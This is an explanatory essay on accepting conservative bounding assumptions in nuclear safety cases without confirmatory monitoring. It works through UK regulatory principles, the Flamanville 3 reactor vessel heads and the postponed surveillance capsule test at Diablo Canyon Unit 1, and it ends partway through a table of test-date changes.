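# Accepting conservative assumptions without confirmatory monitoring in safety cases

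## Safety cases, bounding assumptions and confirmation

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and medical devices, and regulators often use them to decide whether a plant may start up or keep running.

Nearly every safety case contains values that nobody has measured on the plant itself, such as the depth of the worst crack in a vessel or how fast a pipe will thin over the next thirty years. The usual remedy is a bounding assumption ("the bound"), which is a value or condition chosen so that reality should be no worse. The reasoning is that if the plant is safe with the bound, it is also safe with the true value.

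The reasoning holds only as long as the bound does. Confirmatory monitoring is measurement or inspection during operation that could show the bound to be wrong. Plants have run for years without it because inspectors could not reach the part, the operator postponed the test, or nobody asked for one. Whether a regulator may accept a bound without this monitoring is an old question in nuclear safety. It now applies to AI as well, because developers release models based partly on a capability bound, a claim that a model can do no more than a stated amount in a dangerous field.

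### Claims, evidence and a shrinking margin

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judge safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which describe a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, for example that a steel hanger will hold up a pipe for 20 years. The evidence might be test certificates, calculations and inspection records, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, adds that a case should state its assumptions and the limits of its validity.

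The SCSC guidance also distinguishes a valid argument from a sound case. An argument is valid if its steps follow from one another, but the case is not sound while any claim it rests on lacks evidence. SCSC accepts such "aspirational" claims while a project is in development, provided that critical review keeps them from becoming self-fulfilling and someone also looks for counter-evidence. A bounding assumption can remain without evidence for the whole life of a plant if nobody schedules a check to confirm it.

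The numbers in this example are invented. The pipe can put a load of at most 80 kilonewtons (kN) on the hanger, roughly the weight of eight tonnes. The design code requires a safety factor of 1.5, so the hanger must be able to carry 1.5 × 80 = 120 kN. It can carry 200 kN when new, but it weakens as it corrodes. The engineers' best estimate, the value they think most likely with no deliberate bias towards safety, is a loss of 2 kN a year. For the safety case they assume a loss of 4 kN a year, which is the bound.

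The margin is the assumed strength minus the limit below which safety is no longer shown. After *t* years the assumed strength is 200 − 4*t*, so the margin is 80 − 4*t*, which reaches zero in year 20, when the plant retires. The table compares this with what would happen if the true loss were 8 kN a year.

| Year | Assumed strength (kN) | Assumed margin (kN) | Strength if the loss is 8 kN a year | Margin in that case (kN) |
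|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 80 | 200 | 80 |
| 5 | 180 | 60 | 160 | 40 |
| 10 | 160 | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| 15 | 140 | 20 | 80 | −40 |
| 20 | 120 | 0 | 40 | −80 |

In the bad case, the hanger falls below the required strength after year 10, while the paperwork still shows a margin of 40 kN. The hanger can carry the full 80 kN load until year 15, and may last well beyond that if the pipe seldom loads it that heavily, so the operator can infer little about the corrosion rate from the absence of a failure. One measurement in year 5 would have revealed the error by showing a strength of 160 kN instead of the predicted 180 kN.

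Corrosion is only one cause of margin erosion, the shrinking of that distance through ageing, changed use, new knowledge or a changed limit. The margin can also shrink faster than expected without any fault in the hanger. If the operator fits a heavier valve and the largest load rises to 100 kN, the hanger needs a strength of 150 kN, and the assumed strength falls to that level after 12.5 years. If research instead shows that this steel can lose 5 kN a year, the margin lasts 16 years. If a new edition of the code instead raises the safety factor to 2, it lasts 10 years.

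### What a bound rests on

People use these terms less precisely in practice than in the earlier example. In *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by and for UK nuclear operators, the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum illustrates conservatism with a worker's radiation dose in an accident, where the best estimate might be 15 millisieverts (mSv) and the conservative figure 60 mSv. The Forum acknowledges that "best estimate" is ambiguous because people use it for the mean, the median and the most frequent value, which can differ widely when a few values are very high. It prefers the mean. A "worst case" is stronger than a conservative value because it implies that no credible case is worse.

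Engineers also choose bounds because of uncertainty or for convenience, and according to the guide it is sometimes hard to tell which reason applies. An analyst might, for convenience, treat every radioactive source in a store as if it were the strongest one, to avoid a separate calculation for each. Such a bound needs little monitoring if the true values are on record. That does not hold for a bound chosen because the true values are uncertain, and the grounds for that bound determine what sort of measurement could prove it wrong.

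Some bounds rest on a physical maximum. A tank cannot leak more liquid than it holds, and a fire in a store cannot release more radioactive material than the store contains. Such a bound still holds as the system ages, but it can fail if the description of the system is wrong, for example because someone has connected a second tank or the records misstate the contents. A guide from the Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum gives the example of a store of old waste drums with hardly any records. Staff believed that the drums held uranium, and a sample from one leaking drum supported this. But an assay monitor gave positive plutonium readings for every drum, possibly because it could not screen out the signal from one form of uranium. Inside the body, a gram of plutonium does about as much harm as a million grams of uranium, so the size of a drum puts little limit on the possible harm until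 somebody knows what is in it. Under the guide's approach, the safety case would treat the drum that leaked as uranium and assume plutonium for the rest. Operators can check a physical maximum by sampling and weighing the contents and tracing the pipework.

Other bounds come from tests on similar items. For example, a manufacturer breaks fifty hangers from one batch, and the engineers adopt a strength below that of the weakest. The tested items may be newer than the one in the plant or may have been kept in milder conditions, and the sample may be too small to include the bad ones. The guide's figures for 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste show how easily a small sample can miss the extremes. The average activity was 0.3 gigabecquerels, 99 per cent of consignments were at or below 3.4, and the highest to date was 29, about a hundred times the average. A random sample of 20 would have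 had an 82 per cent chance (0.99 to the power 20) of containing nothing above 3.4. Testing the actual item, or samples that have aged beside it, would expose a bad bound. ONR accordingly asks for "fully representative" samples, especially where the part plays a principal role in nuclear safety.

The hanger's 4 kN a year is a trend extended into the future. It will be wrong if corrosion speeds up or a second kind of damage joins the first, and the error is serious near what engineers call a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions brings a large change in consequences. The guide gives the example of a tsunami slightly higher than the sea wall. Projections also go wrong when people explain away past events. The guide describes a safety case author who learned of two fires at a facility in ten years, argued that new precautions ruled out any more, and then assumed one fire in 10,000 years.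 The record was one in five years, a rate 2,000 times higher. Only repeated measurement of the same quantity can test a trend, and it takes at least three readings to show a bend, because two always fit a straight line. ONR also wants inspections frequent enough to give adequate confidence that the operator will find degradation before the part loses its safety function.

### Who must prove it, and how strongly

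Evidence about a bound is usually incomplete, so the decision whether to accept the bound depends heavily on the burden and standard of proof. The party with the burden of proof must establish the claim, and loses if it doesn't. The standard of proof is how strongly that party must establish the claim. US nuclear law, for example, uses the standard of "reasonable assurance".

The burden of proof and the standard of proof are easy to confuse, but the plant can run or stay shut under either burden, depending on the standard. Suppose all the evidence on the hanger makes it 80 per cent likely that the loss stays within 4 kN a year. If the operator has to show this with 95 per cent confidence, the plant stays shut, but if the operator has to show only that it is more likely than not, the plant runs. If the authority instead has to show danger before it can stop the plant, its 20 per cent case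 fails under a standard of more likely than not, but succeeds if a one-in-ten chance of danger is enough.

The burden of proof alone decides the outcome when there is no evidence. If the operator must show safety before running, a missing inspection counts against the operator, who then has a reason to pay for one. The operator instead benefits from the missing inspection, and has a reason not to look, if the authority must show danger before stopping operation. Many ordinary consumer goods are sold under rules closer to the second kind.

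British nuclear law falls into the first category. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the draft of a new edition, explains that nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence from ONR, and that a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case. The edition in force adds that the operator should demonstrate control of a hazard before it poses any risk. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026) says that ONR also has discretion over which licence conditions are necessary or desirable for safety. In principle, ONR could therefore write a particular measurement into a licence.

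The standard of proof is vaguer. In the draft, ONR asks for a more rigorous demonstration when the risk is higher. For parts whose failure would be intolerable, such as the main pressure components of a reactor, the operator should show "with a high degree of confidence" that failure is extremely unlikely. ONR attaches no number to that phrase.

The burden of proof can also shift in practice from the operator to the inspector once a plant is running, because a shutdown is expensive and an inspector who wants one will probably face pressure to say exactly what is wrong. ONR's written policy, however, puts the burden on the operator when the risk from an existing facility exceeds what ONR calls a basic safety level. Operation may then continue only if the operator can demonstrate that no reasonably practicable option would reduce the risk in the short term, and inspectors should seek a clear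 plan for the longer term.

### What the written principles require

ONR says that a safety case should identify its areas of optimism and uncertainty as well as any conservatism it claims, and that operators should offset uncertainty with conservatism "without undue pessimism". In effect, operators have to label a bounding assumption as one so that later readers can recognise it.

The principles on ageing presuppose measurement. Operators should define the safe working life of important components at the design stage and leave an adequate margin between that life and the period of intended use. They should allow for uncertainty in a component's initial state and its rate of decline (the 200 and the 4 in the example). They should then use monitoring, inspection and sampling to verify these assumptions and assess whether the margins will last for the remaining life. ONR expects periodic measurement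 of any material property that could change with time and affect safety.

Under the principles on data and models, operators should likewise show that their data are valid for the circumstances, and should not extrapolate beyond the limits of the data without justification. They should compare models with experience or experiment. Where that is impossible, they may compare them with a different method of calculation, but this is a weaker check because both methods can contain the same mistake. They should then keep collecting data throughout the life of the facility to check or update the analysis. A full safety review normally takes place at least every ten years, with lighter reviews every few years. The hanger that corrodes at twice the assumed rate would run out of margin just as the ten-year review came due.

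ONR allows an exception in "especially difficult circumstances", where testing or inspection in service cannot be done. The operator should then either add design measures to compensate or demonstrate that long-term performance will be adequate without those measures. The principles therefore do not forbid a bound that nobody can check. The second option is looser because the operator can rely on analysis instead of measurement, and ONR's paragraph sets no time limit.

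The 2026 draft tightens some of these principles. ONR extends periodic measurement from material properties to "assumptions" that could change with time, and asks reviewers to revisit the original design assumptions and check that adequate margins remain. The principle on testing in service no longer spells out the exception for difficult circumstances, although a neighbouring principle calls for provision for examination only "where practicable". A new passage covers periods of heightened risk, including the last years of a facility whose margins have become small. It says that a short duration should not be the operator's sole argument, that enhanced surveillance should check that the safety case's assumptions still hold, and that inspectors should be wary of an operator who repeatedly extends the period. The wording may still change. The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's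 *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date of the final version.

ONR's principles are mostly guidance, but US law requires confirmation for the planned high-level nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada. The requirement is in Title 10 of the federal regulations, Part 63, Subpart F (current text in eCFR's *Performance Confirmation Program*), and a separate section on tests makes the programme compulsory (FindLaw's *§ 10.63.74 Tests*). The data must indicate whether conditions underground are within the limits assumed in the licensing review and whether the natural and engineered barriers are functioning as intended (CustomsMobile's *§ 63.131 General requirements*). The programme had to begin while scientists were still studying the site, and it runs until permanent closure. Monitoring of the waste packages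 includes laboratory experiments on their internal condition and must continue "as long as practical" up to closure (Chan Robles' *Performance Confirmation Program*).

This is close to a legal definition of confirmatory monitoring, since the data have to test the regulator's own assumptions. But the duty to provide data applies only "where practicable", and it ends at closure, although the barriers have to work after closure. Monitoring can show that a bound is already wrong while the repository is open, but the safety case for later periods rests on extrapolating a trend.

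### The costs of too much caution

The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum argues against automatically making a bound more pessimistic to compensate for not checking it, first because conservative values multiply. For example, an estimate of dose from an airborne release might multiply the amount of material present, the fraction that escapes and the fraction that filters let through. An analyst who sets each of the three at ten times its best estimate may not notice that the result is 1,000 times the best estimate. The Forum's guide recommends conservative values, at about the 95th percentile, for typically two parameters and mean values for the others. ONR's draft similarly suggests that operators consider the combined effect of multiple conservatisms.

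Second, excess caution can itself do harm. An accident analysis that overstates a risk may call for more inspection and maintenance, which exposes workers to more radiation. It may also delay the dismantling of an old facility, leaving the hazard in place for longer. If some parts of an analysis are pessimistic and others realistic, the ranking of risks will be wrong and people will focus on the wrong ones. In one case, designers gave a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid four cooling coils, enough for the hottest liquid they could imagine. The tank ran too cold, so the operators took two coils out of use. A later safety review found that an idle coil could have leaked, filled with radioactive liquid and carried it outside the shielding when put back into service.

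Operators wrote this guide and also pay for safety measures, so its claims call for some caution. Its examples are anonymous, and it includes no data on how often over-conservatism causes harm. But the complaint has since gained official backing. In November 2025, a taskforce commissioned by the prime minister found that regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, as ONR recounted in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). In June 2026, ONR issued new guidance intended to make safety cases a practical tool for managing risk again, according to its *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026).

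Confirmation can reveal assumptions that are too conservative as well as those that are too optimistic. The guide describes a site that overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp and installed an interlock to keep the area's door shut whenever fuel was present. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trigger the interlock or to be of concern. Measuring the radiation before installation would presumably have saved the expense.

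The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum also warns that operators tend to treat hidden conservatism as a reserve. They may cite the same conservatism each time they find something unexpected, until it has all been used and the safety case has become optimistic. Suppose that the hanger could really carry 240 kN when new, but the safety case assumed 200 kN. Corrosion then turns out to remove 5 kN a year, which over 20 years is 20 kN more than the case assumed, and the operator rightly cites the spare 40 kN. When the heavier valve raises the required strength by 30 kN, the operator cites the same 40 kN again, although the two changes together require 50 kN.

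## Flamanville 3: a time limit where inspection was not possible

ONR's principles let an operator rely on analysis where a part cannot be inspected in service, and they set no time limit on this. The French nuclear safety authority, ASN, did set a limit when it faced the same problem at Flamanville 3 in Normandy, an EPR (a large pressurised-water reactor) owned by the utility EDF. The steel vessel that holds the reactor's fuel has a domed bottom head and a domed closure head, which is its removable lid. Both heads contain too much carbon, and EDF could not show that it would be able to inspect the closure head properly during the reactor's life.

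### Excess carbon in the domes

Areva NP, now called Framatome, forged the domes in 2006 and 2007. The top of a large steel ingot solidifies last, and carbon collects there. The forge should have cut that part away, but left some in the centre of each dome.

French rules required Areva NP to show that it had such unevenness under control, a step called technical qualification. The company tested a similar dome, made for an American project, and told the regulator, ASN, at the end of 2014 that the results were poor. *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR* (2017), by ASN and the French radiation protection institute, IRSN, reports that six samples absorbed an average of 52 joules on impact and the worst absorbed 36, while the rules required 60. The carbon-rich zone was about a metre wide and extended past the middle of the dome's thickness. IRSN's *Note on the assessment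 of the serviceability of the closure head* (2017) puts the carbon content at up to 0.32 per cent, compared with an expected maximum of 0.22 per cent.

Extra carbon makes steel stronger but reduces its toughness, which is its ability to resist the growth of a crack. Vessel steel is brittle when cold and ductile when hot, and carbon raises the temperature at which it changes from one to the other. A sudden rush of cold water could therefore stress the steel when it is least able to stop a crack. If the vessel broke, nothing would cool the fuel. The reactor had no equipment to deal with such a break because its safety case ruled one out.

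Since the domes had failed technical qualification, Areva NP needed special permission to use them. ASN could grant it only if Areva NP justified the request and showed, in particular, that the risks were adequately prevented or mitigated. The manufacturer therefore had the burden of proof, although the word "adequately" left ASN largely free to set the standard of proof.

### The bounding argument

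A vessel breaks in this way only if a harmful flaw, insufficiently tough steel and a heavy load coincide. Areva NP chose a pessimistic value for each.

Areva NP based its assumed flaw on inspections during manufacture, which had found nothing at or above the detection limit. ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017) explains that Areva NP then assumed both domes contained the smallest flaw the inspections could detect, 10 mm high and 20 mm long, since anything larger should have shown up. Most of the calculations used a longer flaw, 10 by 60 mm, at right angles to the surface, where pressure and heat would pull hardest on it. But Areva NP could guarantee detection at this size only for rough flaws, and could miss a smooth one deep inside the steel.

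Measuring toughness means breaking the steel, so Areva NP cut up three full-size replica domes from British and American projects. Engineers express toughness as a reference temperature, and a higher value means the steel stays brittle at higher temperatures. The highest value in the carbon-rich steel was 5 °C. To allow for differences between the replicas and the real domes, Areva NP added 15 °C for the closure head and 25 °C for the bottom head. It added another 15 °C to both for ageing over 60 years. Neutron damage to the vessel wall beside the core is a separate mechanism, which matters at Diablo Canyon. The totals at the outer surface were 35 °C for the closure head and 45 °C for the bottom head, compared with −5 °C in the original design.

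To determine the loads on the domes, Areva NP listed the events that could suddenly heat or cool them, from ordinary start-ups to pipe breaks, and picked the worst in each frequency class. One of them was an unintended start of the safety injection pumps, which could chill the bottom head from 55 °C to 15 °C. ASN and IRSN challenged several of Areva NP's assumptions. For example, its method could seriously underestimate how fast cold water would flow along the bottom head, so the company had to redo the calculation.

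The last step combined all three in a reserve factor, which had to be at least 1:

reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress at the flaw)

The safety factor is larger for more frequent events. The table shows the results for a 10 mm flaw in the outer surface. The "original design" columns use a reference temperature of −5 °C, and the "excess carbon" columns use 35 °C and 45 °C.

| Frequency of event, per year of reactor operation | Safety factor | Closure head, original design | Closure head, excess carbon | Bottom head, original design | Bottom head, excess carbon |
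|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Every value is above 1, so both domes passed. The lowest is 1.1, for the bottom head, where the toughness is 1.1 × 1.6 = 1.76 times the stress at the flaw. But the margin above 1 had fallen from 1.3 to 0.1. The bottom head's reference temperature could rise by another 15 °C before the reserve factor reached 1. That equals the allowance for ageing, so ageing could raise the reference temperature by twice the assumed amount before the dome failed the test.

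The result is more sensitive to the size of the flaw. Areva NP also tested a flaw 20 mm high and 120 mm long, and the bottom head again passed with a reserve factor of 1.1, but at a milder reference temperature of 19 °C. The factor for the 10 mm flaw at that temperature was 1.5, so doubling the flaw reduced it by about a quarter. A similar reduction at 45 °C would lower the 10 mm flaw's factor from 1.1 to roughly 0.8, which fails. This estimate is rough, but it shows how much the result depended on there being no larger flaw, either at the start or later.

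The manufacturing records also gave cause for doubt. Areva NP found an internal file on the closure head in the forge's archives, with impact results of 52, 96 and 32 joules marked "unofficial results". The final manufacturing report listed 102, 96 and 92 joules. Even the unofficial values met the design code, and Areva NP repeated many of the tests at ASN's request, with satisfactory results. It also repeated the ultrasonic inspection of the bottom head. It could not reinspect the closure head because the fittings already installed were in the way, so the assumption about flaws in the closure head still depended on the original inspection.

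### Why the two domes got different terms

ASN and IRSN checked the calculations with their own analyses and accepted them for both domes, but they disagreed with Areva NP about in-service inspection. Areva NP argued that it was unnecessary because the domes had no harmful flaws and the company knew of no mechanism that could create one or make one grow.

ASN and IRSN did not know of such a mechanism either. But they pointed out that French reactors had repeatedly developed unpredicted kinds of cracking, sometimes soon after start-up, which inspections, leak detection or pressure tests had revealed. They also relied on defence in depth, the principle that several independent layers of protection should back one another up. Careful manufacture, the layer that prevents defects, had fallen short. In their view, calculation alone could not make up for that, so EDF had to strengthen the layer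 that detects defects. Their argument seems better than Areva NP's, which covered only the mechanisms the company knew about.

EDF then offered periodic ultrasonic inspections. For the bottom head, the proposed probes would have found only cracks within 3° of either of two directions, which is 12° out of 180°, or less than 7 per cent of possible orientations. ASN and IRSN replied that this would not significantly strengthen the second layer, and asked for more probes or repeated passes at different angles. Without that objection, EDF could have reported regular inspections of the bottom head that would have missed most cracks.

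The closure head was harder to inspect because more than a hundred tubes for control rods and instruments pass through it. EDF expected to inspect about half of the zone around the tube openings and 80 per cent of the steel between them, again only for cracks in certain directions. It supplied no data on how well the method would work. It offered to spend until the end of 2025 studying whether the method was feasible and, if it was not, to replace the head at the first ten-yearly outage.

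In June 2017 ASN chose an earlier date, announcing that the bottom head could stay in service with periodic inspections but that the closure head could be used only until the end of 2024. It explained that making a new head would take about seven years, so one could be ready by then. The limit was therefore based on the manufacturing schedule, and nobody had calculated how long the existing head would remain sound.

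ASN set a time limit for the closure head but not for the bottom head because EDF could inspect only the bottom head. The closure head had the larger margin. For a 10 mm flaw during reactor operation, its reserve factor never fell below 1.5, compared with a low of 1.1 for the bottom head. The closure head was also easier to replace. Operators had already replaced many closure heads at other reactors, whereas replacing the bottom head would have required EDF to lift out the vessel and rebuild part of the surrounding structure, which EDF and Areva NP estimated would take 86 months. ASN's decisions could be read as asking for whatever was feasible in each case, but it did refuse to let the closure head stay in service indefinitely on the basis of a calculation.

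ASN (2018) then gave formal authorisation on 9 October 2018, conditional on inspections during operation and a test programme to monitor how the carbon-rich steel ages with heat, which would check the 15 °C allowance. The public consultation drew more than 500 responses. In one, *Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, Laponche (2018) objected that the domes had failed technical qualification and blamed a decade of technical errors and concealment by Areva and EDF. ASN and IRSN agreed that the domes had failed qualification, but they had attributed the excess carbon to poor technical assessment, not concealment. The dispute was over whether later calculation and inspection could make up for the failed qualification.

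### How the limit moved

When ASN announced its position in 2017, EDF planned to start the reactor at the end of 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head*. The planned start had slipped to autumn 2019 by the time of the authorisation, and to the first quarter of 2024 by 2023. With a 2024 start, the closure head would have reached its time limit after less than a year of use.

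Framatome asked ASN to move the limit to the first refuelling outage, which it expected 15 to 18 months after commissioning. ASN (2023) agreed because the head would still be used less than ASN had accepted in 2018 and EDF would avoid a separate shutdown during 2024 to replace it. ASN warned that if the project suffered another significant delay, EDF would have to reconsider whether to fit the new head before commissioning. Framatome was due to deliver that head at the end of summer 2024. After a public consultation, *Décision n° 2023-DC-0760 de l’Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 16 mai 2023* (2023) formally made the change.

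EDF loaded the fuel on 8 May 2024. World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* (2025) dates the beginning of start-up to September 2024 and grid connection to December. The reactor reached full power only on 14 December 2025, and EDF shut it down for the outage on 26 September 2026.

| | Start of use | End of use | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in June 2017 | End of 2018 | End of 2024 | About 6 years |
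| Plan in October 2018 | Autumn 2019 | End of 2024 | About 5 years |
| Plan in May 2023 | First quarter of 2024 | First refuelling outage | 15 to 18 months |
| What happened | Fuel loaded 8 May 2024 | 26 September 2026 | About 28 months |

The head stayed in use for almost 21 months after the original limit, and for about ten months longer than the longest forecast of 2023. *Stärkster Atomreaktor Frankreichs geht vom Netz*, an Austrian news report on the shutdown from krone.at, reports that the deadline moved several times. But ASN announced one formal change, after which the limit was tied to an event instead of a date, and that event happened later than planned.

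EDF expects the outage to last about 350 days, Boursorama reported. The work includes replacing the closure head and carrying out the first full inspection of the reactor, which French rules require within 30 months of fuel loading. EDF had also promised to carry out the first qualified inspection of the bottom head, meaning one with a formally approved method, during this outage.

ASNR, ASN's successor, noted in its *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 20 mai 2026* (2026) that EDF had not yet validated its programmes for in-service monitoring of the main primary circuit and was using drafts to prepare the work. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 1er juillet 2026* (2026) noted that EDF's outage file omitted the references for the non-destructive examination methods it would use on that circuit. The inspectors still considered the preparation appropriate overall.

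On 1 October, while EDF was still shutting the reactor down and had not yet replaced the head, a faulty boron meter started the safeguard systems. *350 jours d’arrêt et déjà un incident* (2026) quotes ASNR as saying that the situation was stable and that EDF must analyse the causes.

### Whether the limit did the work of monitoring

A time limit reduces the harm that an unknown mechanism can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the closure head contained an undetected crack 9 mm high. If it grew by 0.2 mm a year, it would still be below 9.5 mm after 28 months, but would reach 21 mm over the reactor's 60-year design life. If it grew by 5 mm a year, it would pass 10 mm within three months, and the limit would not help. The limit therefore protected well against slow damage but poorly against the early cracking that ASN and IRSN had seen in other French reactors.

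EDF took the closure head out of use before any inspection after start-up would have taken place, so over those 28 months the limit gave about as much protection as EDF's inspection plan would have done. Even the bottom head was not due for a qualified inspection until the 2026 outage, and EDF had planned the first automated inspection of the closure head for two years after that.

The time limit did not produce any information about the head. An inspection could have shown that the 10 mm assumption was wrong, but removing the head tests the assumption only if somebody then examines it. Boursorama describes plans to store the old head on site for two years and then send it to a radioactive waste centre, and mentions no examination. Cutting up the carbon-rich zone would show whether the assumption had held and provide steel that had aged in a real reactor.

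One of ASN's two reasons for moving the limit was stronger than the other. Shorter use is a sound reason where damage builds up with time in service, and the head stayed well within the five years that ASN had accepted in 2018. But time in service is only a rough guide to wear, because starting up and shutting down also cause thermal shocks, and a new reactor goes through many tests. The reactor had produced 9.9 terawatt-hours by the time of the shutdown, equivalent to about eight and a half months at full output, but that figure is not a measure of the number of shocks. The other reason, avoiding a separate shutdown, concerned cost and convenience. ASN's warning about further delay was also too narrow, since it covered only delay before commissioning and much of the delay came afterwards.

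Still, a time limit that can be extended is stronger than no limit. Because the authorisation had an end date, Framatome had to ask for more time and give reasons. Without an end date, ASN would have had to justify stopping a reactor that had passed its safety calculations. ASN could have kept this advantage in 2023 by setting a latest date for the refuelling outage. A limit of 18 months after fuel loading, the upper end of Framatome's forecast, would have expired in November 2025, and Framatome would have had to apply again a month before the reactor first reached full power.

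## Diablo Canyon Unit 1: a confirming test postponed from 2007 to 2025

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) placed steel samples inside the Unit 1 reactor at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the coast of California, to find out how brittle the reactor vessel was becoming. It planned to test one set, Capsule B, in about 2007, but repeatedly postponed the test with approval from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and removed the capsule only in April 2025. A year later, the NRC renewed the reactor's licence for 20 years before it had received the test report.

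### How neutrons embrittle a vessel

The concern at Diablo Canyon is that fast neutrons from the core displace atoms in the vessel wall. As the damage builds up, the steel stays brittle at higher and higher temperatures. The Flamanville domes, by contrast, were less tough from the start because of excess carbon. In both cases, the main danger is a sudden rush of cold water, which engineers call a pressurised thermal shock if the vessel is still under pressure.

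Copper and nickel speed up the damage. Unit 1's welds contain about 0.2 per cent copper, which came from a protective coating on the welding wire, and about 1 per cent nickel. These figures come from an expert declaration by Digby Macdonald, a materials scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The declaration accompanies *Errata to Request for Hearing* (2023), a petition by San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and Friends of the Earth, two groups opposed to the plant. This chemistry is a bigger problem for Unit 1 than the number of neutrons. The NRC projected that the vessel wall would receive about 1.26 × 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre in 40 years, roughly a fifth of the level at which the agency was planning new rules for heavily irradiated vessels.

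A surveillance capsule is a container of steel samples that sits between the core and the vessel wall. After the operator removes it, a laboratory breaks the samples with a swinging hammer at various temperatures and finds the temperature at which they absorb 41 joules. The shift is the rise in that temperature since the steel was new.

Capsule B's samples aged faster than the wall because the capsule was nearer the core and received neutrons at 3.46 times the wall's rate. Engineers count the reactor's age in effective full-power years (EFPY), the time it would have needed at full power to produce the same energy. PG&E installed Capsule B at 5.86 EFPY, so by 33 EFPY its samples would have aged by (33 − 5.86) × 3.46 = 93.9 EFPY, according to PG&E's *Revision to the Unit 1 Reactor Vessel Material Surveillance Program Withdrawal Schedule* (2011). A capsule can therefore show the wall's condition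 decades ahead, provided the reactor keeps running in much the same way.

### The calculation for the limiting weld

The US regulation on thermal shock, 10 CFR 50.61, uses a reference temperature like the one in the Flamanville calculations:

reference temperature = initial value + predicted shift + allowance for uncertainty

The regulation calls the last term a margin, but it is separate from the margin between the result and the limit. The other two terms depend on these formulas:

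predicted shift = chemistry factor × *f*^(0.28 − 0.10 log *f*)

allowance = 2 × √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here *f* is the neutron exposure in units of 10¹⁹ neutrons per square centimetre, and the chemistry factor comes from a table indexed by copper and nickel content. The two sigmas are the standard deviations of the initial value and the shift.

The screening limit is 270 °F (132 °C) for plates, forgings and vertical welds, and 300 °F (149 °C) for welds that run around the vessel. A vessel above the limit would not necessarily break in an accident, but its operator would have to reduce the number of neutrons reaching the wall and, if that was not enough, justify further operation with a more detailed analysis.

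PG&E removed Capsule V in 2002, and Westinghouse, the reactor's designer, reported the results in *Analysis of Capsule V from Pacific Gas and Electric Company Diablo Canyon* (Rawluszki, Conermann and Hagler, 2003). Westinghouse calculated that weld 3-442C, the weld that comes closest to its limit, would have a reference temperature of 250.9 °F at 32 effective full-power years (EFPY), then the planned end of the reactor's life. The limit for that weld is 270 °F.

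The regulation's default values reproduce this figure. The default initial value for welds of this kind is −56 °F, with a standard deviation of 17 °F, and the standard deviation of the shift is 28 °F. The allowance is therefore 2 × √(17² + 28²) = 65.5 °F. That leaves 241.4 °F for the shift, which at an exposure of 1.26 means a chemistry factor of about 227, close to the table's value for a weld with this much copper and nickel. The whole sum is then:

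−56 + 241.4 + 65.5 = 250.9 °F

This split of the bound into an estimate and an allowance is a reconstruction. Without the allowance, the estimate would be 185 °F. The bound was 251 °F, 19 °F below the limit of 270 °F. Macdonald notes that only 14 of the 72 reference temperatures in a 2006 NRC list were at least as high as Unit 1's.

The next table repeats the calculation for other dates, assuming a constant rate of exposure up to 2025 and using PG&E's later projection of 2.01 × 10¹⁹ as the maximum for 60 years.

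| Reactor age (EFPY) | Date or milestone | Exposure (10¹⁹ per cm²) | Reference temperature (°F) | Margin (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3 | Capsule V removed, 2002 | 0.56 | 200 | 70 |
| 20.7 | About 2009 | 0.82 | 223 | 47 |
| 32 | End of life as planned in 2003 | 1.26 | 251 | 19 |
| 35 | Capsule B removed, April 2025 | 1.38 | 256 | 14 |
| 54 | 60 years of operation | 2.01 | 280 | −10 |

On default values, the weld would have exceeded the limit before the end of a 20-year licence renewal, so PG&E needed better evidence to justify running for that long. If capsule data are credible, the operator may replace the table's chemistry factor with a measured one and halve the 28 °F, which cuts the allowance to 44 °F. According to Macdonald, PG&E based its 2011 case for 60 years of operation partly on data from another reactor, Palisades.

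### How the test date moved

PG&E had three capsules (S, Y and V) containing weld metal. It added four more (A to D) in 1992 and told the NRC that they would provide data on the limiting materials for up to 60 years of operation. It would test Capsule B at 19.2 effective full-power years (EFPY), which the petitioners estimate was around 2007.

| NRC decision | New date for removing Capsule B | Background |
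|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 20.7 EFPY, about 2009 | The NRC extended the licence from September 2021 to November 2024 |
| September 2008 | 21.9 EFPY, about 2010 | PG&E was considering licence renewal and wanted samples with 60 years' exposure |
| October 2010 | 23.2 EFPY, May 2012 | The NRC approved the request four days after PG&E's letter |
| March 2012 | 33 EFPY, May 2022 | An industry programme wanted samples with more exposure |
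| July 2023 | Autumn 2023 or spring 2025 | PG&E was preparing a new application for licence renewal |

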